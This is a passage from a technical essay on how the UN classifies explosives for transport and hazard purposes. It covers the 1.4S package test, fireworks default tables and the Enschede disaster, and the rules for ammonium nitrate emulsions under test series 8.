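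Canada sent the UN examples of packages that achieved this, and Leach and Brennan (2008) reprinted them in *Classification of 1.4S Explosives* for ICAO's dangerous goods panel. One box held 84 electric detonators, each bundled with its own wire to weaken the blast. Another held 50, each in its own small box, with fibreboard panels between the boxes. When the laboratory fired one detonator in each package, none of the others went off.

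### Shaped charges and the space between them

A shaped charge is an explosive packed behind a hollow metal cone, which the explosion turns into a narrow, fast jet. Oil companies use these charges to punch holes in the walls of wells. Shaped charges have more than one UN number. The Australian Government's *Explosives (Authorised Commonwealth Explosives) Order 2024* (2024) lists UN 0059, shaped charges without a detonator, as 1.1D, while UN 0441, for the same kind of article, is classified as 1.4S.

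Until 2011, the US Department of Transportation approved new shaped charges in families, based on the weight of explosive in a single charge. Weiss, Friedman and Erwin (2019), in *Default Classification of Conical Shaped Charges*, explain that under these approvals a manufacturer could change the thickness or metal of the case without new tests. The department could find no scientific reason for this, so it stopped the family approvals and required test series 6 for every new design. It later paid for research by Weiss and his colleagues to find rules that would make most of those tests unnecessary.

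In one set of experiments, researchers detonated a 22 g block of C-4, a plastic explosive, beside a shaped charge containing about 23 g of explosive.

| Shaped charge | Block touching the case | Block a short distance away |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc case, HMX explosive | Detonated in both tests | No detonation at 13 mm (two tests) or 25 mm (one test) |
| Steel case, HMX explosive | Partial reaction | No detonation at 2.5 mm |
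| Steel case, hexanitrostilbene | No detonation | No detonation at 2.5 mm |

For the zinc charges, 13 mm of air was enough to prevent a second explosion. All three designs contained about the same amount of explosive, so a rule based on weight alone would not have distinguished between them. There were only nine tests, and they used the blast from a bare block. In a real package, a charge would also throw pieces of its case at its neighbours, so 13 mm is not a safe packing distance.

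### What group S means and what it is worth

A group S package must contain any hazardous effects of an accident unless fire has already degraded the package. In that case, blast and fragments may escape, as long as they do not significantly hinder firefighters or other emergency workers close by.

The main commercial benefit of group S is the access to passenger aircraft that 1.4B detonators lack.

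Leach and Brennan brought the issue to the ICAO panel because experts disagreed about what "confined within the package" meant. The panel members from the United Kingdom and the International Air Transport Association had long believed that no flame or projectile should leave the package. Another expert replied that shaped charges could not meet that standard, although many were already classified as 1.4S.

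In British applications, some companies had requested the 1.4S code for detonators that embedded themselves in a 3 mm steel plate and cracked it. Others wanted the same code for shaped charges that had made holes many centimetres across. The skin of an aircraft can be less than 1 mm thick, and Leach and Brennan also warned that the pressure from a detonation might destroy a pressurized airframe. They gave the panel three options: do nothing, restrict some 1.4S explosives to cargo aircraft, or clarify the criteria.

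### Why the older tests missed the problem

Canada had pointed out the weakness ten years earlier, in the United Nations' *Additional Test for 1.4 and 1.4 S Classification* (1998). Tests 6(a) and 6(b) set off an explosive inside its package, but their criteria concern only mass explosion. The bonfire test, 6(c), separates the milder divisions, but the fire damages the package before the contents react. None of the three tests checked whether an undamaged package could contain an accidental explosion, although the definition of group S depends on this.

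A bonfire can also give a misleadingly mild result. A small amount of high explosive may only burn in a fire but detonate if set off as designed. Canada proposed repeating test 6(a) without the sand or earth around the package, so that any effects outside the package would be visible.

Canada's 1998 proposal also included new criteria for the rest of Division 1.4. Its later proposal to the United Nations, *Additional test for determining 1.4S classification* (2006), limited the test to group S and reported test results. In each test, Canada fired one shaped charge, of a type already classified as 1.4S, inside a package. The explosion often tore the package apart and made holes in the witness screens. Canada then moved nearly all of these products to 1.4D and noted that some designs might behave like Division 1.2.

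Canada also described a shaped charge that went off when it fell on a floor. This is weaker evidence than the firing tests, which used complete packages. The charge was not in its package, and Canada acknowledged that the packaging might have cushioned the fall.

### Test 6(d) step by step

The United Nations' *Additional test for 1.4S classification* (2007) contains Canada's detailed draft of the test. For a package of articles, the procedure is:

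1. The technician places one complete package on a 3 mm steel plate on the ground, with nothing around it to confine the explosion.
2. The technician sets off one article near the centre, using the article's own means of initiation if possible. If it has none, the technician makes it function as designed or swaps it for another article with the same effect.
3. After a safe waiting period, the technician checks the plate, the package and the surroundings for damage, and can also use video.
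4. The laboratory carries out three trials, unless an earlier one is decisive, and adds more if the results are unclear.

An explosive cannot be classified in group S if it has any hazardous effect outside its package. Defining a hazardous effect took longer than designing the apparatus, and Canada revised the criteria in September 2008.

| What the technician checks | Failure in the 2007 draft | Failure in the September 2008 draft |
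|---|---|---|
| Steel plate | Any damage | A dent or a hole |
| Flame | Reaches more than 1 m from the package | Could ignite nearby material, such as a sheet of paper 25 cm away |
| Package | Breaks up and scatters, along with its contents | Breaks up and throws out explosive contents |
| Fragments | A metal fragment with more than 8 joules of energy | Anything that passes completely through the packaging |

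The 2008 draft is stricter about fragments than the older draft, which would have allowed a 23 g object with 8 joules of energy to leave the package. Leach and Brennan calculated that such an object would be travelling at more than 90 km/h. Under the 2008 draft, even a slow fragment counts as a failure if it passes completely through the packaging, but a fragment stuck in the wall of the box does not. The competent authority can make allowance for damage caused by the initiator rather than the article.

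Canada's examples included two clear failures. One was a box of 50 shaped charges, packed in two layers with pairs facing each other. In each of three trials, three or four charges reacted, the plate had a hole in it, and the remaining charges landed over a wide area. The other was a box of 20 power device cartridges, which ignited one after another and produced flames up to 2 metres high.

A box of 60 non-electric detonators passed with no visible effect outside. The box of 84 electric detonators broke open and released some of its contents, but it also passed because Canada judged that nothing hazardous had happened outside the package. The criterion covers contents that the explosion throws out, so a laboratory has to decide whether a detonator found on the ground was thrown there or fell out of the box.

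### Objections and special provision 347

The explosives industry opposed the test. The Institute of Makers of Explosives' *Additional test for 1.4S classification* (2008) argues that Canada had not shown that the existing procedure gave wrong results when laboratories applied it properly. The institute knew of no transport or workplace accident involving packaged 1.4S shaped charges. It also complained that Canada had supplied no data on other articles, which might lose their classification without good reason.

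The institute's criticism of the wording was harder to dismiss. The 2007 draft excluded a package from group S for "damage to the witness plate", and the institute asked whether a scratch, a discoloured patch or a pinhole would count. The later wording, "denting or perforation", settles most of these questions, although it gives no minimum size for a dent.

Canada had the better argument on the need for the test. The lack of accidents suggests that the risk was low, but group S is defined by what happens if an article goes off, not how often. Packages with holes blown through them did not meet that definition. Canada suggested that manufacturers could improve the packaging to keep the classification, or accept a different one.

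In 2008 the Sub-Committee had two proposals to choose from. Canada's revised proposal, *Explosives and related matters* (United Nations, 2008), included more examples of results. The United States' narrower alternative, *Additional test for Division 1.4S shaped charges* (United Nations, 2008), would add a special provision requiring a new test only for UN 0441, the 1.4S shaped charges.

The fifth edition of the United Nations Manual, which includes the 2008 amendments, added the unconfined package test, test 6(d), for 1.4S. The Model Regulations apply it through special provision 347, which is attached to particular entries in the Dangerous Goods List. A consignor can use one of those entries only if test 6(d) has shown that any hazardous effects stay inside the package. If the package fails, the article needs another classification, such as 1.4B for a detonator or 1.4D for a shaped charge.

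Leach and Brennan had listed ten 1.4S entries that they believed the problem affected, including detonators for blasting and for ammunition, shaped charges, bursting charges and catch-all entries for explosive articles and substances. Small arms ammunition was not on the list, and Canada had never intended the test for products that are mild enough without special packaging.

The committee used the same approach for electronic detonators, which received their own entries in the 2017–2018 cycle. Boston's *UN Decisions and the Explosives Industry* lists them as UN 0511 (1.1B), UN 0512 (1.4B) and UN 0513 (1.4S). Special provision 347 applies only to the 1.4S entry.

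### When the explosive leaves its package

Suppose a storekeeper takes 1.4S detonators out of their dividers and puts them together in a drawer to save space. The detonators are unchanged, but nothing now stops one from setting off the next, so the precautions for 1.4S may be far too weak. The Institute of Makers of Explosives opposed test 6(d), but it also noted that shaped charges are not 1.4S when they are unpackaged or badly packaged.

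The same applies to factories, workshops and drilling sites, where people have to unpack explosives to use them. Repacking fireworks in bulk raises a similar problem. A transport classification is useful in these cases only if someone knows which package it describes and whether the explosive is still in it.

This dependence on packaging was a weakness of the GHS, which used the transport divisions for labels in storage and at work. *United Nations Changes to Explosives Hazard Classification Benchmarks*, from MSIAC, a NATO centre for munitions safety, described the old GHS scheme as "ill-suited" to explosives outside their transport packaging. Removing the word "transport" from much of the Manual in 2019 did not solve the problem, because a division could still depend on a box that the user had thrown away.

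### The 2021 GHS chapter on explosives

The UN published a new explosives chapter in the ninth edition of the GHS on 14 September 2021. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Edition GHS Includes Revisions to Chapter 2.1 Explosives and Decision Logic*, the aim was to deal better with explosion hazards when goods are not in transit. 3E, a chemical compliance company, reports that two new categories replaced the previous GHS list of unstable explosives and six divisions. The transport rules kept their divisions.

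Category 1 covers explosives that have no division, including those too unstable to transport. It also generally covers explosives removed from the packaging on which their division depended. Category 2 covers explosives that have a division and are still in the necessary packaging. Its three subcategories are 2A, for the highest hazard, and 2B and 2C, for milder products in Division 1.4.

The new chapter also defines "primary packaging", which is roughly the minimum packaging that should stay on the explosive until someone uses it. This matters because a user may discard the outer box long before opening the inner one. A product can qualify for 2B or 2C only if it needs nothing beyond its primary packaging to prevent a serious explosion. A detonator that qualifies for 1.4S only because of dividers in the outer box therefore does not automatically qualify for a mild GHS category.

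A product's workplace label under the new chapter can therefore be more severe than its transport label. This may confuse a worker who sees both, but the transport label is for a closed package on a truck, while the workplace label is for an explosive that someone may be about to unpack.

Like the rest of the GHS, the chapter applies only where a government adopts it. The European Union's 2019 update, for example, incorporated changes from the sixth and seventh editions, which still used the old divisions. A company that sells the same detonators in several countries may have to label them by division in one and by category in another, depending on which edition each country follows.

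## Classifying fireworks by default table instead of by test

Test series 6 is much less practical for fireworks, which come in so many designs, than for a detonator that a factory makes to one design for years. *Risk analysis of fireworks transport in cargo container ships* (Branka, Marlair and Nedelec, 2010) estimates that Europe imports about 8,000 containers of fireworks a year. Most come from China, which has between 4,000 and 7,000 manufacturers, and a single container usually holds 5 to 20 different products.

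Many exporters got round the problem by understating the hazard. Ships that will take explosives are hard to find, so a milder label made a container easier to send. When authorities at the ports of Hamburg and Felixstowe checked containers before unloading, they found some fireworks with no classification and others labelled 1.4G that belonged in a more hazardous division. Some exporters avoided the explosives class by declaring their fireworks as toys.

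In 1991, two explosions destroyed a fireworks plant at Culemborg in the Netherlands and damaged buildings up to 900 metres away. Myatt and Bale (2011), in *Hazards associated with the large-scale storage of fireworks*, report that the site was licensed for Divisions 1.3 and 1.4 and a little black powder, but some of the 1.3 fireworks behaved like Division 1.1. Investigators considered three possible explanations: the labels were wrong, more powerful explosives nearby set off the milder ones all at once, or fireworks in bulk react more violently than the few packages in a test. According to ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents, the Dutch authorities then recommended separate classification procedures for storage instead of reusing transport classes.

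### Enschede, 13 May 2000

Nine years later, Dutch sites were still using transport classes for storage. One of them was S.E. Fireworks, which stored and repacked imported fireworks in a residential district of Enschede, a city of about 150,000 people near the German border. According to *Explosion of a fireworks warehouse* (2009) by BARPI, the French government office that analyses industrial accidents, the site began as a store for 18 tonnes of consumer fireworks. Its permitted quantity rose to 105 tonnes in 1997 and nearly 159 tonnes in 1999, almost all of it for Division 1.4.

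By May 2000 the company was using a concrete bunker with 17 cells, seven prefabricated garages with thin concrete walls, and 16 steel shipping containers, two of them without permission. Nearly all the fireworks had 1.4 labels. Investigators later worked out what had been stored there and reclassified it.

| Division | Permitted (tonnes) | Stored, by the investigators' estimate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
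| 1.1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 153.7 |
| 1.4 | 136 | 16.3 |

The investigators based these figures on a default classification from the transport rules, not on tests of the fireworks, and their inventory relied partly on witnesses' memories. The permitted amounts add up to 138 tonnes, less than the overall limit that BARPI reports.

The disaster happened on a Saturday, when the company was closed. Its workshop, cell C2, contained about 900 kg of fireworks, some in open boxes, although the permit allowed fireworks there only during working hours. A fire started in the workshop shortly before 3 pm. *Enschede 13 May 2000* (Wiers, 2016) gives a timeline, and BARPI adds some details.

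| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:03 | Neighbours report a fire |
| 15:08 | Firefighters arrive and find several fires |
| 15:15 | The owners tell the firefighters that the site holds only 1.4 fireworks |
| 15:22 | Cell C4 is on fire and fireworks are flying across the site |
| 15:28 | Two containers are burning |
| 15:34 | One container explodes; about 40 seconds later the garages start exploding one after another |
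| 15:35 | Cell C11 explodes, followed by the rest of the bunker and the other containers |

Weerheijm, van Wees and colleagues (2002), in *The fireworks disaster in Enschede*, describe three explosions of increasing violence, all within an hour of a moderate fire. The garages exploded with the force of about 800 kg of TNT and produced a fireball 85 metres across. The bunker explosion, equivalent to 4 or 5 tonnes of TNT, left a crater 13 metres wide, and people heard it 15 km away.

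Wiers counts 23 dead, including four firefighters, and 947 injured. BARPI gives 22 dead, three missing and 974 injured. According to Wiers, the explosions destroyed 200 houses and damaged another 282 in the immediate area and 1,500 outside it. Estimates of the cost range from €500 million to about €1 billion.

Investigators never established what started the fire. An appeal court acquitted a man whom a lower court had convicted of arson. The company's two directors each received 15 months in prison for offences that included negligently causing a fatal explosion.

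### How much the wrong labels mattered

The company had about 12% more fireworks than its permit allowed in total, but the wrong labels concealed a much larger excess. Under the divisions that the investigators later assigned, the permit would have covered only about 18 of the 177 tonnes on the site.

However, correct labels would not have predicted the final blast. Fireworks in Division 1.3 are not supposed to mass explode, and the investigators put only 1.6 tonnes of fireworks in Division 1.1. The Dutch authorities assumed that 30% of a firework's weight was explosive, so those 1.6 tonnes contained about half a tonne of explosive. Myatt and Bale put the power of flash composition at no more than 1.3 times that of TNT, so half a tonne could not have produced a blast equivalent to 4 or 5 tonnes of TNT. Either the investigators' figure for Division 1.1 was too low or milder fireworks exploded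 as well.

BARPI supports the second explanation. It reports that fireworks which should have been 1.3 at most went from burning to exploding. Confinement probably contributed, because concrete cells and steel containers hold in heat and pressure. Myatt and Bale note that strong stores may increase the danger for this reason. The layout then helped the fire spread, as the containers stood less than a metre apart and many of their doors faced the bunker's doors. The bunker's sprinklers also had to be turned on by hand.

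Weak enforcement is harder to separate from the labelling problem, since more accurate classification would have achieved little unless someone was willing to act on it. The Oosting commission, the official board of inquiry, found that earlier inspections had shown that labels on Chinese fireworks generally understated the hazard, so the operators must have known. Wiers reports that the commission thought the government knew too, and that the false labels were meant to avoid higher transport costs. In Enschede, the same municipal official advised on permits and inspected the sites, and inspectors who learned of violations did not issue fines.

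The labels may have led to deaths more directly through what the owners told the firefighters at 15:15. The first large explosion came 19 minutes later, which might have given them enough time to withdraw and move the onlookers back.

There is also a dispute about how well the explosion is understood. TNO, a Dutch research institute that investigated it, told the judiciary in 2001 that the company had stored too many fireworks and that they were too powerful. NL Times reported that TNO also applied for European Union research funding on the grounds that nobody could determine the cause and that the explosions were "inexplicable". A critic, Van Buitenen, saw this as a sign of scientific fraud, and TNO said it would respond if he made a complaint. TNO's two statements are compatible, because investigators can know that a store was dangerously full without knowing why burning fireworks exploded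 together.

### How the default table works

The UN was working on a default table before the 2004 accident at Kolding in Denmark, although Branka and colleagues present the table as a response to that accident and the earlier one at Enschede. The United Nations' *Default system for classification of fireworks* (2003), a proposal from the United States, mentions an attempt in the previous two years that ended without agreement. The table was in the Model Regulations by 2007.

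To use the table, a classifier needs to know the type of firework, its size, the mass of its pyrotechnic composition and how much of that is flash composition. The table assigns one of four codes, 1.1G, 1.2G, 1.3G or 1.4G, but never 1.4S. The rows for aerial shells below come from the United Nations' *Amendments to the UN Firework Classification Table* (2007), a British paper, so a classifier would need to check them against the current edition. A colour shell bursts into coloured stars or a similar visual effect.

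| Aerial shell | Default |
|---|---|
| Report shell of any size | 1.1G |
| Colour shell, 180 mm or more | 1.1G |
| Colour shell under 180 mm, more than 25% flash composition | 1.1G |
| Colour shell under 180 mm, 25% flash composition or less | 1.3G |
| Colour shell up to 50 mm, or with up to 60 g of pyrotechnic composition, and at most 2% flash composition | 1.4G |

A colour shell 150 mm across with 20% flash composition is below the limits for both diameter and flash content, so it goes in 1.3G. A 100 mm colour shell with 30% flash composition goes in 1.1G because it exceeds the flash limit, even though it has less than a third of the first shell's volume.

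Small changes can also alter the first shell's classification. If the manufacturer sells it already loaded in its launching tube, it becomes 1.2G. If the manufacturer enlarges it to 180 mm, it becomes 1.1G even without flash composition.

At Enschede, the Dutch investigators put shells in Division 1.1 only if they were at least 12 inches (about 305 mm) across. Two bunker cells, C13 and C15, together held about 7.6 tonnes of 8 and 10 inch shells, all above the UN table's 180 mm limit. Under that table, those two cells alone contained nearly five times as much Division 1.1 material as the investigators counted on the whole site.

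The table applies only to fireworks in fibreboard boxes. If a box contains fireworks from more than one division, the most hazardous one determines the classification of the whole box, unless series 6 results show otherwise. The same rule applies to a battery, which is a set of fireworks joined to fire from one or two fuses.

A firework that isn't in the table needs testing. In 2007 Britain noticed that comets, a common type that fires a single effect from a tube more than 30 mm wide, were missing from the table, and proposed a new entry for them. But a 60 mm comet with 10% flash composition did not fit any of the three proposed specifications.

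Series 6 test results can replace a firework's default classification with a stricter or more lenient one. HSE's *UN default scheme for fireworks* confirms that a classification from test results takes precedence. An authority whose tests support or contradict the table should send the data to the UN Sub-Committee.

### Which powders count as flash composition

An accident at Ferrensby in England in 1998 shows why the table measures flash composition separately. A display operator put 100 partly dismantled rockets in a steel kiln and lit them to dispose of them. The 2.65 kg of flash composition ignited almost at once and blew off the doors, one of which killed him. Myatt and Bale think complete rockets would probably not have exploded together.

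The UN's earlier definition of flash composition excluded some new powders that behaved the same way. In 2006 the Sub-Committee therefore agreed to count a powder as flash composition if it makes the bang, bursts the firework open or launches it, unless it burns slowly enough in a test.

The test is a smaller version of the ignition test in series 2, with 0.5 g of powder instead of 5 g. The laboratory runs three trials and times the same rise in pressure. In the United Nations' *HSL Flash Composition Test* (2008), Britain proposed that a powder should count as flash composition if the rise takes 8 milliseconds or less.

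The draft left open whether to use the average of the three results or the fastest, a choice that could decide the outcome for a powder near the limit. Its four example powders took between 0.70 and 4.98 milliseconds, so they didn't show how well the test worked near 8 milliseconds. The test became Appendix 7 of the Manual in the 2009 United Nations edition.

The United States proposed a different test in the United Nations' *A proposed new DDT test and criteria for flash compositions* (2010), where DDT stands for deflagration-to-detonation transition. Britain then tried both tests on the same powders and reported the results in the United Nations' *A follow-on report on the comparison of the results obtained* (2012). In the United Nations' *Proposed modification of the US Flash Composition Test* (2013), the United States proposed changing its test to cover deflagration as well as detonation.

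The eventual compromise accepted either test. Under the later wording in Law Insider's *Flash composition definition*, a powder is exempt if it takes more than 6 milliseconds in the British test or gets a "−" in the American one. The definition now also covers powders used in waterfalls, but it is otherwise more lenient than the 2006 version, because the time limit is lower and a powder that fails one test can still be exempted by the other.

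The choice of time limit can change a shell's division. Suppose that half of the flash composition in the 100 mm shell is its bursting charge, and that this powder takes 7 milliseconds in the British test. Under the 8 millisecond limit, the bursting charge counts as flash composition, so the shell's share is 30% and it stays in 1.1G. Under the 6 millisecond limit, the bursting charge doesn't count, so the share falls to 15% and the same shell moves to 1.3G.

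American regulators have continued to study bursting charges. A-P-T Research tested how the percentage of fine metal powder in a bursting charge might affect a firework's classification, in work done for the US Department of Transportation.

### The CHAF trials

A default table can't be more reliable than the tests behind it, and after Enschede there were doubts about whether small tests could predict what happens in a full store. *Quantification and control of the hazards associated with the transport and storage*, an entry in the EU's CORDIS research database, describes the UN tests as designed for high explosives and munitions and possibly inappropriate, in many cases, for fireworks in bulk. The EU funded the CHAF project to investigate this. Its partners were Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL), TNO and Germany's materials testing institute, BAM.

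In an earlier trial, HSL set fire to a steel container of firework shells whose explosive content totalled 2.6 tonnes. The doors burst open and the sides bulged, but the shells went off one after another over about 20 seconds. At Uffculme in England in 1998, a worker started a fire by cutting a fuse with scissors, and a container exploded with a force equivalent to 200 to 250 kg of TNT. The CHAF partners wanted to know why some full containers explode while others burn through their contents.

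The laboratories planned to start with the standard UN tests on packaged fireworks, using extra instruments to measure temperature, pressure and heat radiation. They would then develop new tests that imitated the confinement in a store. Finally, they would set fire to packaged display fireworks in full-size steel containers and concrete structures, and compare the results with those of the smaller tests.

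CHAF's literature review had already suggested that composition would affect the hazard. The powders used for bangs tend to set off neighbouring fireworks by shock, which can cause a mass explosion, while black powder more often spreads the reaction by flame, which is less likely to cause one.

Myatt and Bale report that in "the vast majority of cases" the UN division correctly predicted how fireworks behaved in large stores, with some significant exceptions. Branka and colleagues, citing CHAF, write that some fireworks that normally produce intense heat, including fountains and rockets, may mass explode when densely stored.

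This is good evidence that the UN tests work for most fireworks. It is less reassuring for someone who runs a warehouse with dozens of products, because a single exception could set off the rest.

### Do the defaults overstate the hazard?

According to Branka and colleagues, the default is supposed to represent the worst case for each type of firework. A manufacturer with an unusually mild product can reasonably object that the default puts the product in too high a division, which makes it harder to ship. The table also doesn't account for better packaging, although dividers inside a box can be enough to move fireworks from 1.1G to 1.3G, or from 1.3G to 1.4G.

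Regulators answer that anyone who disagrees with a default classification can have the product tested. This is fair in principle, but it most benefits companies that sell large amounts of a single product. France has tried to reduce this problem by sharing the work of testing. BARPI reports that the French institute INERIS helped compile a national default table from the results of many earlier tests.

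The defaults can also be milder than a test result would be. In its 2003 proposal, the United States acknowledged that most fireworks, even small ones, would fail the 1.4G criteria in a test because they throw burning pieces more than 15 metres. It still proposed classifying small fireworks as 1.4G without testing, citing safety analyses and years of practical experience. The final table has different limits, but it also allows many small fireworks into 1.4G without a test.

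In 2024, a study for the Dutch parliament concluded that even consumer fireworks with a mild classification can mass explode in a storage fire, according to the University of Twente's *UT report 'Lessons from two fireworks disasters' presented*. The study's leader told NL Times that the hazard classification is often wrong. Manufacturers often pack lighter fireworks in mesh to get a lower classification, but the researchers found that the mesh is less safe than people assume.

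The team's evidence included about 250,000 pages of documents. After the Enschede disaster, the Dutch government required 800 metres between professional fireworks stores and their surroundings, which forced more than half of the stores to close or move. Radboud University, where one of the researchers works, reports that safety distances for fireworks stores have gradually shrunk since the disasters.

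Default classifications that are too mild are also less likely to be discovered. A company that thinks its default is too strict has a reason to pay for a test, but one whose product has an undeserved 1.4G has a strong reason to avoid testing. The authorities would have to find those products by testing fireworks that nobody has complained about.

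## Ammonium nitrate at the boundary between oxidizer and explosive

Ammonium nitrate is hard to classify because most of it is used as fertilizer and much of the rest goes into explosives for mines and quarries. *Reducing Risks Associated with Ammonium Nitrate*, by GICHD, a Geneva centre for humanitarian demining, explains that the pure salt does not burn readily, but that it makes combustible material mixed with it burn faster, even without air.

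### One chemical, several entries

The Dangerous Goods List has several entries for ammonium nitrate, and the right one depends on purity, the product's other ingredients and sometimes a test result.

| Entry | What it covers | Class or division |
|---|---|---|
| UN 0222 | Ammonium nitrate with more than 0.2% combustible material, or with a "+" in test series 2 | 1.1D |
| UN 0332 | Some finished blasting explosives | 1.5D |
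| UN 1942 | Ammonium nitrate with at most 0.2% combustible material | 5.1 |
| UN 2067 | Fertilizers with a high ammonium nitrate content | 5.1 |
| UN 3375 | Emulsions, suspensions and gels that still need processing to become blasting explosives | 5.1 |
| UN 2071 | Some compound fertilizers | 9 |
| None | Fertilizers outside all these limits that show no relevant hazard | Unregulated |

The 0.2% limit on combustible material includes organic substances, calculated as carbon. The limit is a legal threshold, and the chemical's behaviour does not change abruptly there. The European Union's *Dispositions techniques concernant les engrais à base de nitrate d'ammonium* (2020) uses the same figure for fertilizers with at least 31.5% nitrogen. It also limits how much oil they can absorb, which keeps very porous grades off the farm market.

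Special provision 370 determines what belongs in UN 0222, the explosive entry. Boston reports that the UN Sub-Committee reworded it in the 2017–2018 cycle at the request of the explosives industry. A substance now meets the criteria if it contains too much combustible material or gives a "+" in test series 2; previously, both were required. The provision also excludes every commercial grade of ammonium nitrate from UN 0222, even one that gives a "+" in series 2.

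### Why ordinary prills leave the explosives class

Most solid ammonium nitrate comes as prills, small beads that pour easily. The United Nations Manual lists test results for both denser and more porous kinds.

| Test | Denser prills, series 1 | Denser prills, series 2 | Porous prills, series 1 | Porous prills, series 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap test | + | − | + | + |
| Koenen test | + | − | + | − |
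| Time/pressure test | − | − | Varies | Varies |

In the series 1 gap test, the denser prills broke all 40 cm of the steel tube, although they only bulged the plate. With the acrylic block in place for series 2, only 25 cm of the tube broke, and the result changed to "−". The Koenen test result changes similarly, because the prills' limiting diameter of 1 mm meets the 1 mm cut-off in series 1 but not the 2 mm cut-off in series 2.

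The denser prills therefore get three "−" results in series 2 and are not classified as explosives, even though series 1 showed that they can explode. The classifier then considers classifying them as an oxidizer.

Porous prills are much closer to the boundary between oxidizer and explosive. They made a hole in the plate with or without the acrylic block. In the time/pressure test, one trial never reached the required pressure, while two others reached it in 5 and 15 milliseconds, under the 30 millisecond limit. The Manual also contains two Koenen results for low-density ammonium nitrate. One table gives a limiting diameter of 1 mm, which is a "+" in series 1, and another gives less than 1 mm, which is a "−".

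A test on one grade is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the two are chemically identical.

### Classifying solid fertilizers by composition

An amendment to the sixth edition of the United Nations Manual added a section on solid fertilizers based on ammonium nitrate. The section classifies them mainly by composition, so a manufacturer does not have to run the full set of explosives tests on every blend.

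The classifier first works out how much ammonium nitrate the product contains. The ammonium and nitrate may come from different ingredients, so the calculation counts each pair of them as ammonium nitrate. The classifier then looks at the combustible material and the other ingredients, and compares the totals with the limits.

A nearly pure product within the 0.2% limit goes in Division 5.1. A compound fertilizer, which supplies at least two of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, can qualify for Class 9 in either of two ways:

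- It has at most 70% ammonium nitrate and at most 0.4% combustible material.
- It has at most 45% ammonium nitrate, with no limit on combustible material.

Class 9 covers some compound fertilizers that can fill a ship's hold with toxic gas, a different danger from explosion. Once part of the load gets hot, these fertilizers keep decomposing after the heat source has gone. The laboratory tests for this by filling an open trough with the fertilizer and heating one end. If the decomposition does not spread through the whole sample, the fertilizer is not dangerous goods. A fertilizer that fails the trough test is subject to the UN rules only when carried by sea or air.

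This method works well for a product that leaves the factory with a known composition, but it can't account for diesel, sawdust or other contaminants that get into the pile later.

### Emulsions and test series 8

Mines often receive ammonium nitrate as an emulsion, with tiny droplets of its solution suspended in oil. Workers turn the emulsion into an explosive at or near the blast site. A United Nations (2000) working paper proposed a Division 5.1 entry for emulsions that become explosives "only after further processing prior to use", provided they passed a new series of tests. The committee adopted test series 8 in December 2002, and the United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2003) contains the original text.

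The entry depends on a generous reading of the flow chart's question about the manufacturer's purpose. A product reaches series 8 only if the manufacturer did not make it to produce an explosive effect. An emulsion whose only use is to become an explosive still meets this condition, because someone has to process it first.

| Test | What counts as a failure | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 8(a), stability | The sample heats itself to at least 6 °C above the test chamber within seven days | It is an unstable explosive and cannot travel |
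| 8(b), shock | A shock through 70 mm of acrylic leads to a clean hole in a 20 mm steel plate | It enters the explosives class |
| 8(c), Koenen | The laboratory cannot get three trials without an explosion in at most five attempts, using a 2 mm hole | It becomes a candidate for Division 1.5, or may qualify for test 8(e) |
| 8(e), burning pressure | The sample can keep burning at a pressure below 5.6 megapascals | It becomes a candidate for Division 1.5 |

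For test 8(a), the chamber is 20 °C hotter than the highest temperature expected during transport, or at the loading temperature if that is higher.

The criterion in 8(b) is more lenient than the one in the ordinary gap test, where a completely broken tube is enough for a "+". Several emulsions in the Manual's examples broke the tube but only dented the plate, so they passed. Emulsions that the manufacturer had already sensitized to make them easier to detonate usually made a hole and failed.

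The choice of booster also affects the severity of the test. According to calibration data in the 2003 United Nations text, 70 mm of acrylic lets through a shock of 3.53 gigapascals with one permitted booster and 4.08 gigapascals with another, about 16% more. An emulsion near the limit could pass with the first booster and fail with the second.

An emulsion that fails test 8(b) goes in Division 1.1 unless it qualifies as a very insensitive explosive. One that fails the heating test goes through test series 5, and belongs in Division 1.5 if it passes and Division 1.1 if it doesn't. The 2019 flow chart puts an emulsion that passes series 5 in "Division 5.1", apparently a misprint for 1.5. A shipper who followed the chart as printed would ship the emulsion as an oxidizer even though it had failed the heating test.

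### The minimum burning pressure test

An emulsion that is not especially violent can still fail the Koenen test if its solids block the small hole and pressure bursts the tube. The Manual allows up to two repeats when this happens.

Boston reports that Orica, an explosives manufacturer, found that some emulsions get false positives, which the industry linked to high water content and oils that do not evaporate easily. Canada and the Institute of Makers of Explosives then proposed test 8(e), which the committee adopted in 2018. An emulsion can use it only if it took more than 60 seconds to react in the Koenen test and contains more than 14% water.

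The technician puts the emulsion in a small steel tube with a slit along the top, places the tube in a vessel of pressurized argon and heats a wire inside the sample. The technician lowers the pressure for the next trial if the sample burns completely and raises it if not. After at least 12 trials, the technician calculates the minimum burning pressure as the midpoint between the highest pressure at which burning stopped and the lowest at which it continued.

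A high value is reassuring because it means the emulsion will not keep burning unless the surrounding pressure is already high. The Manual's nine examples range from 0.93 to 14.24 megapascals. Four pass, including one at 5.72, barely above the limit of 5.6.

The industry had an interest in this change because it can move a product from the explosives class to the oxidizers. But the change also had a good technical reason, since a blocked hole is weak evidence of how a large tank would behave. Restrictions on the new test also prevent a manufacturer from choosing it simply because a product failed the old one.

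### The argument over the vented pipe test

Test 8(d), the vented pipe test, checks whether an emulsion that qualifies as an oxidizer is suitable for portable tanks, which hold far more emulsion than a Koenen tube and take much longer to heat in a fire. In the original version, the technician fills a steel pipe about 31 cm wide and 61 cm long, leaves a 78 mm vent at the top, and keeps the pipe over a fire of about 800 °C for at least 30 minutes or until the emulsion has had time to react. The emulsion fails if the pipe explodes or breaks into pieces.

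The test was unpopular from the start. The United Nations' *Proposal for the adoption of a “Modified” Vented Pipe Test* (2004), submitted by Sweden, reports that, at a July 2002 meeting, Scandinavian and South African experts recommended against using wood fires for classification. Australia offered a version with a calibrated gas burner. The working group kept the wood-fired test for the time being and asked for the gas version to be developed further.

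By September 2003, laboratories in Australia and Spain had run 87 trials with gas burners. Sweden considered the results reproducible but said the criteria were among the hardest parts to define. Researchers had inferred several of the possible hazards but had not yet demonstrated them experimentally.

Sweden's solution was a time limit. The laboratory would first measure how long the burner took to boil water in the same vessel, then calculate how long the emulsion had to last:

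Required time = 2.8 × water heating time + (maximum shipping temperature − starting temperature) / heating rate

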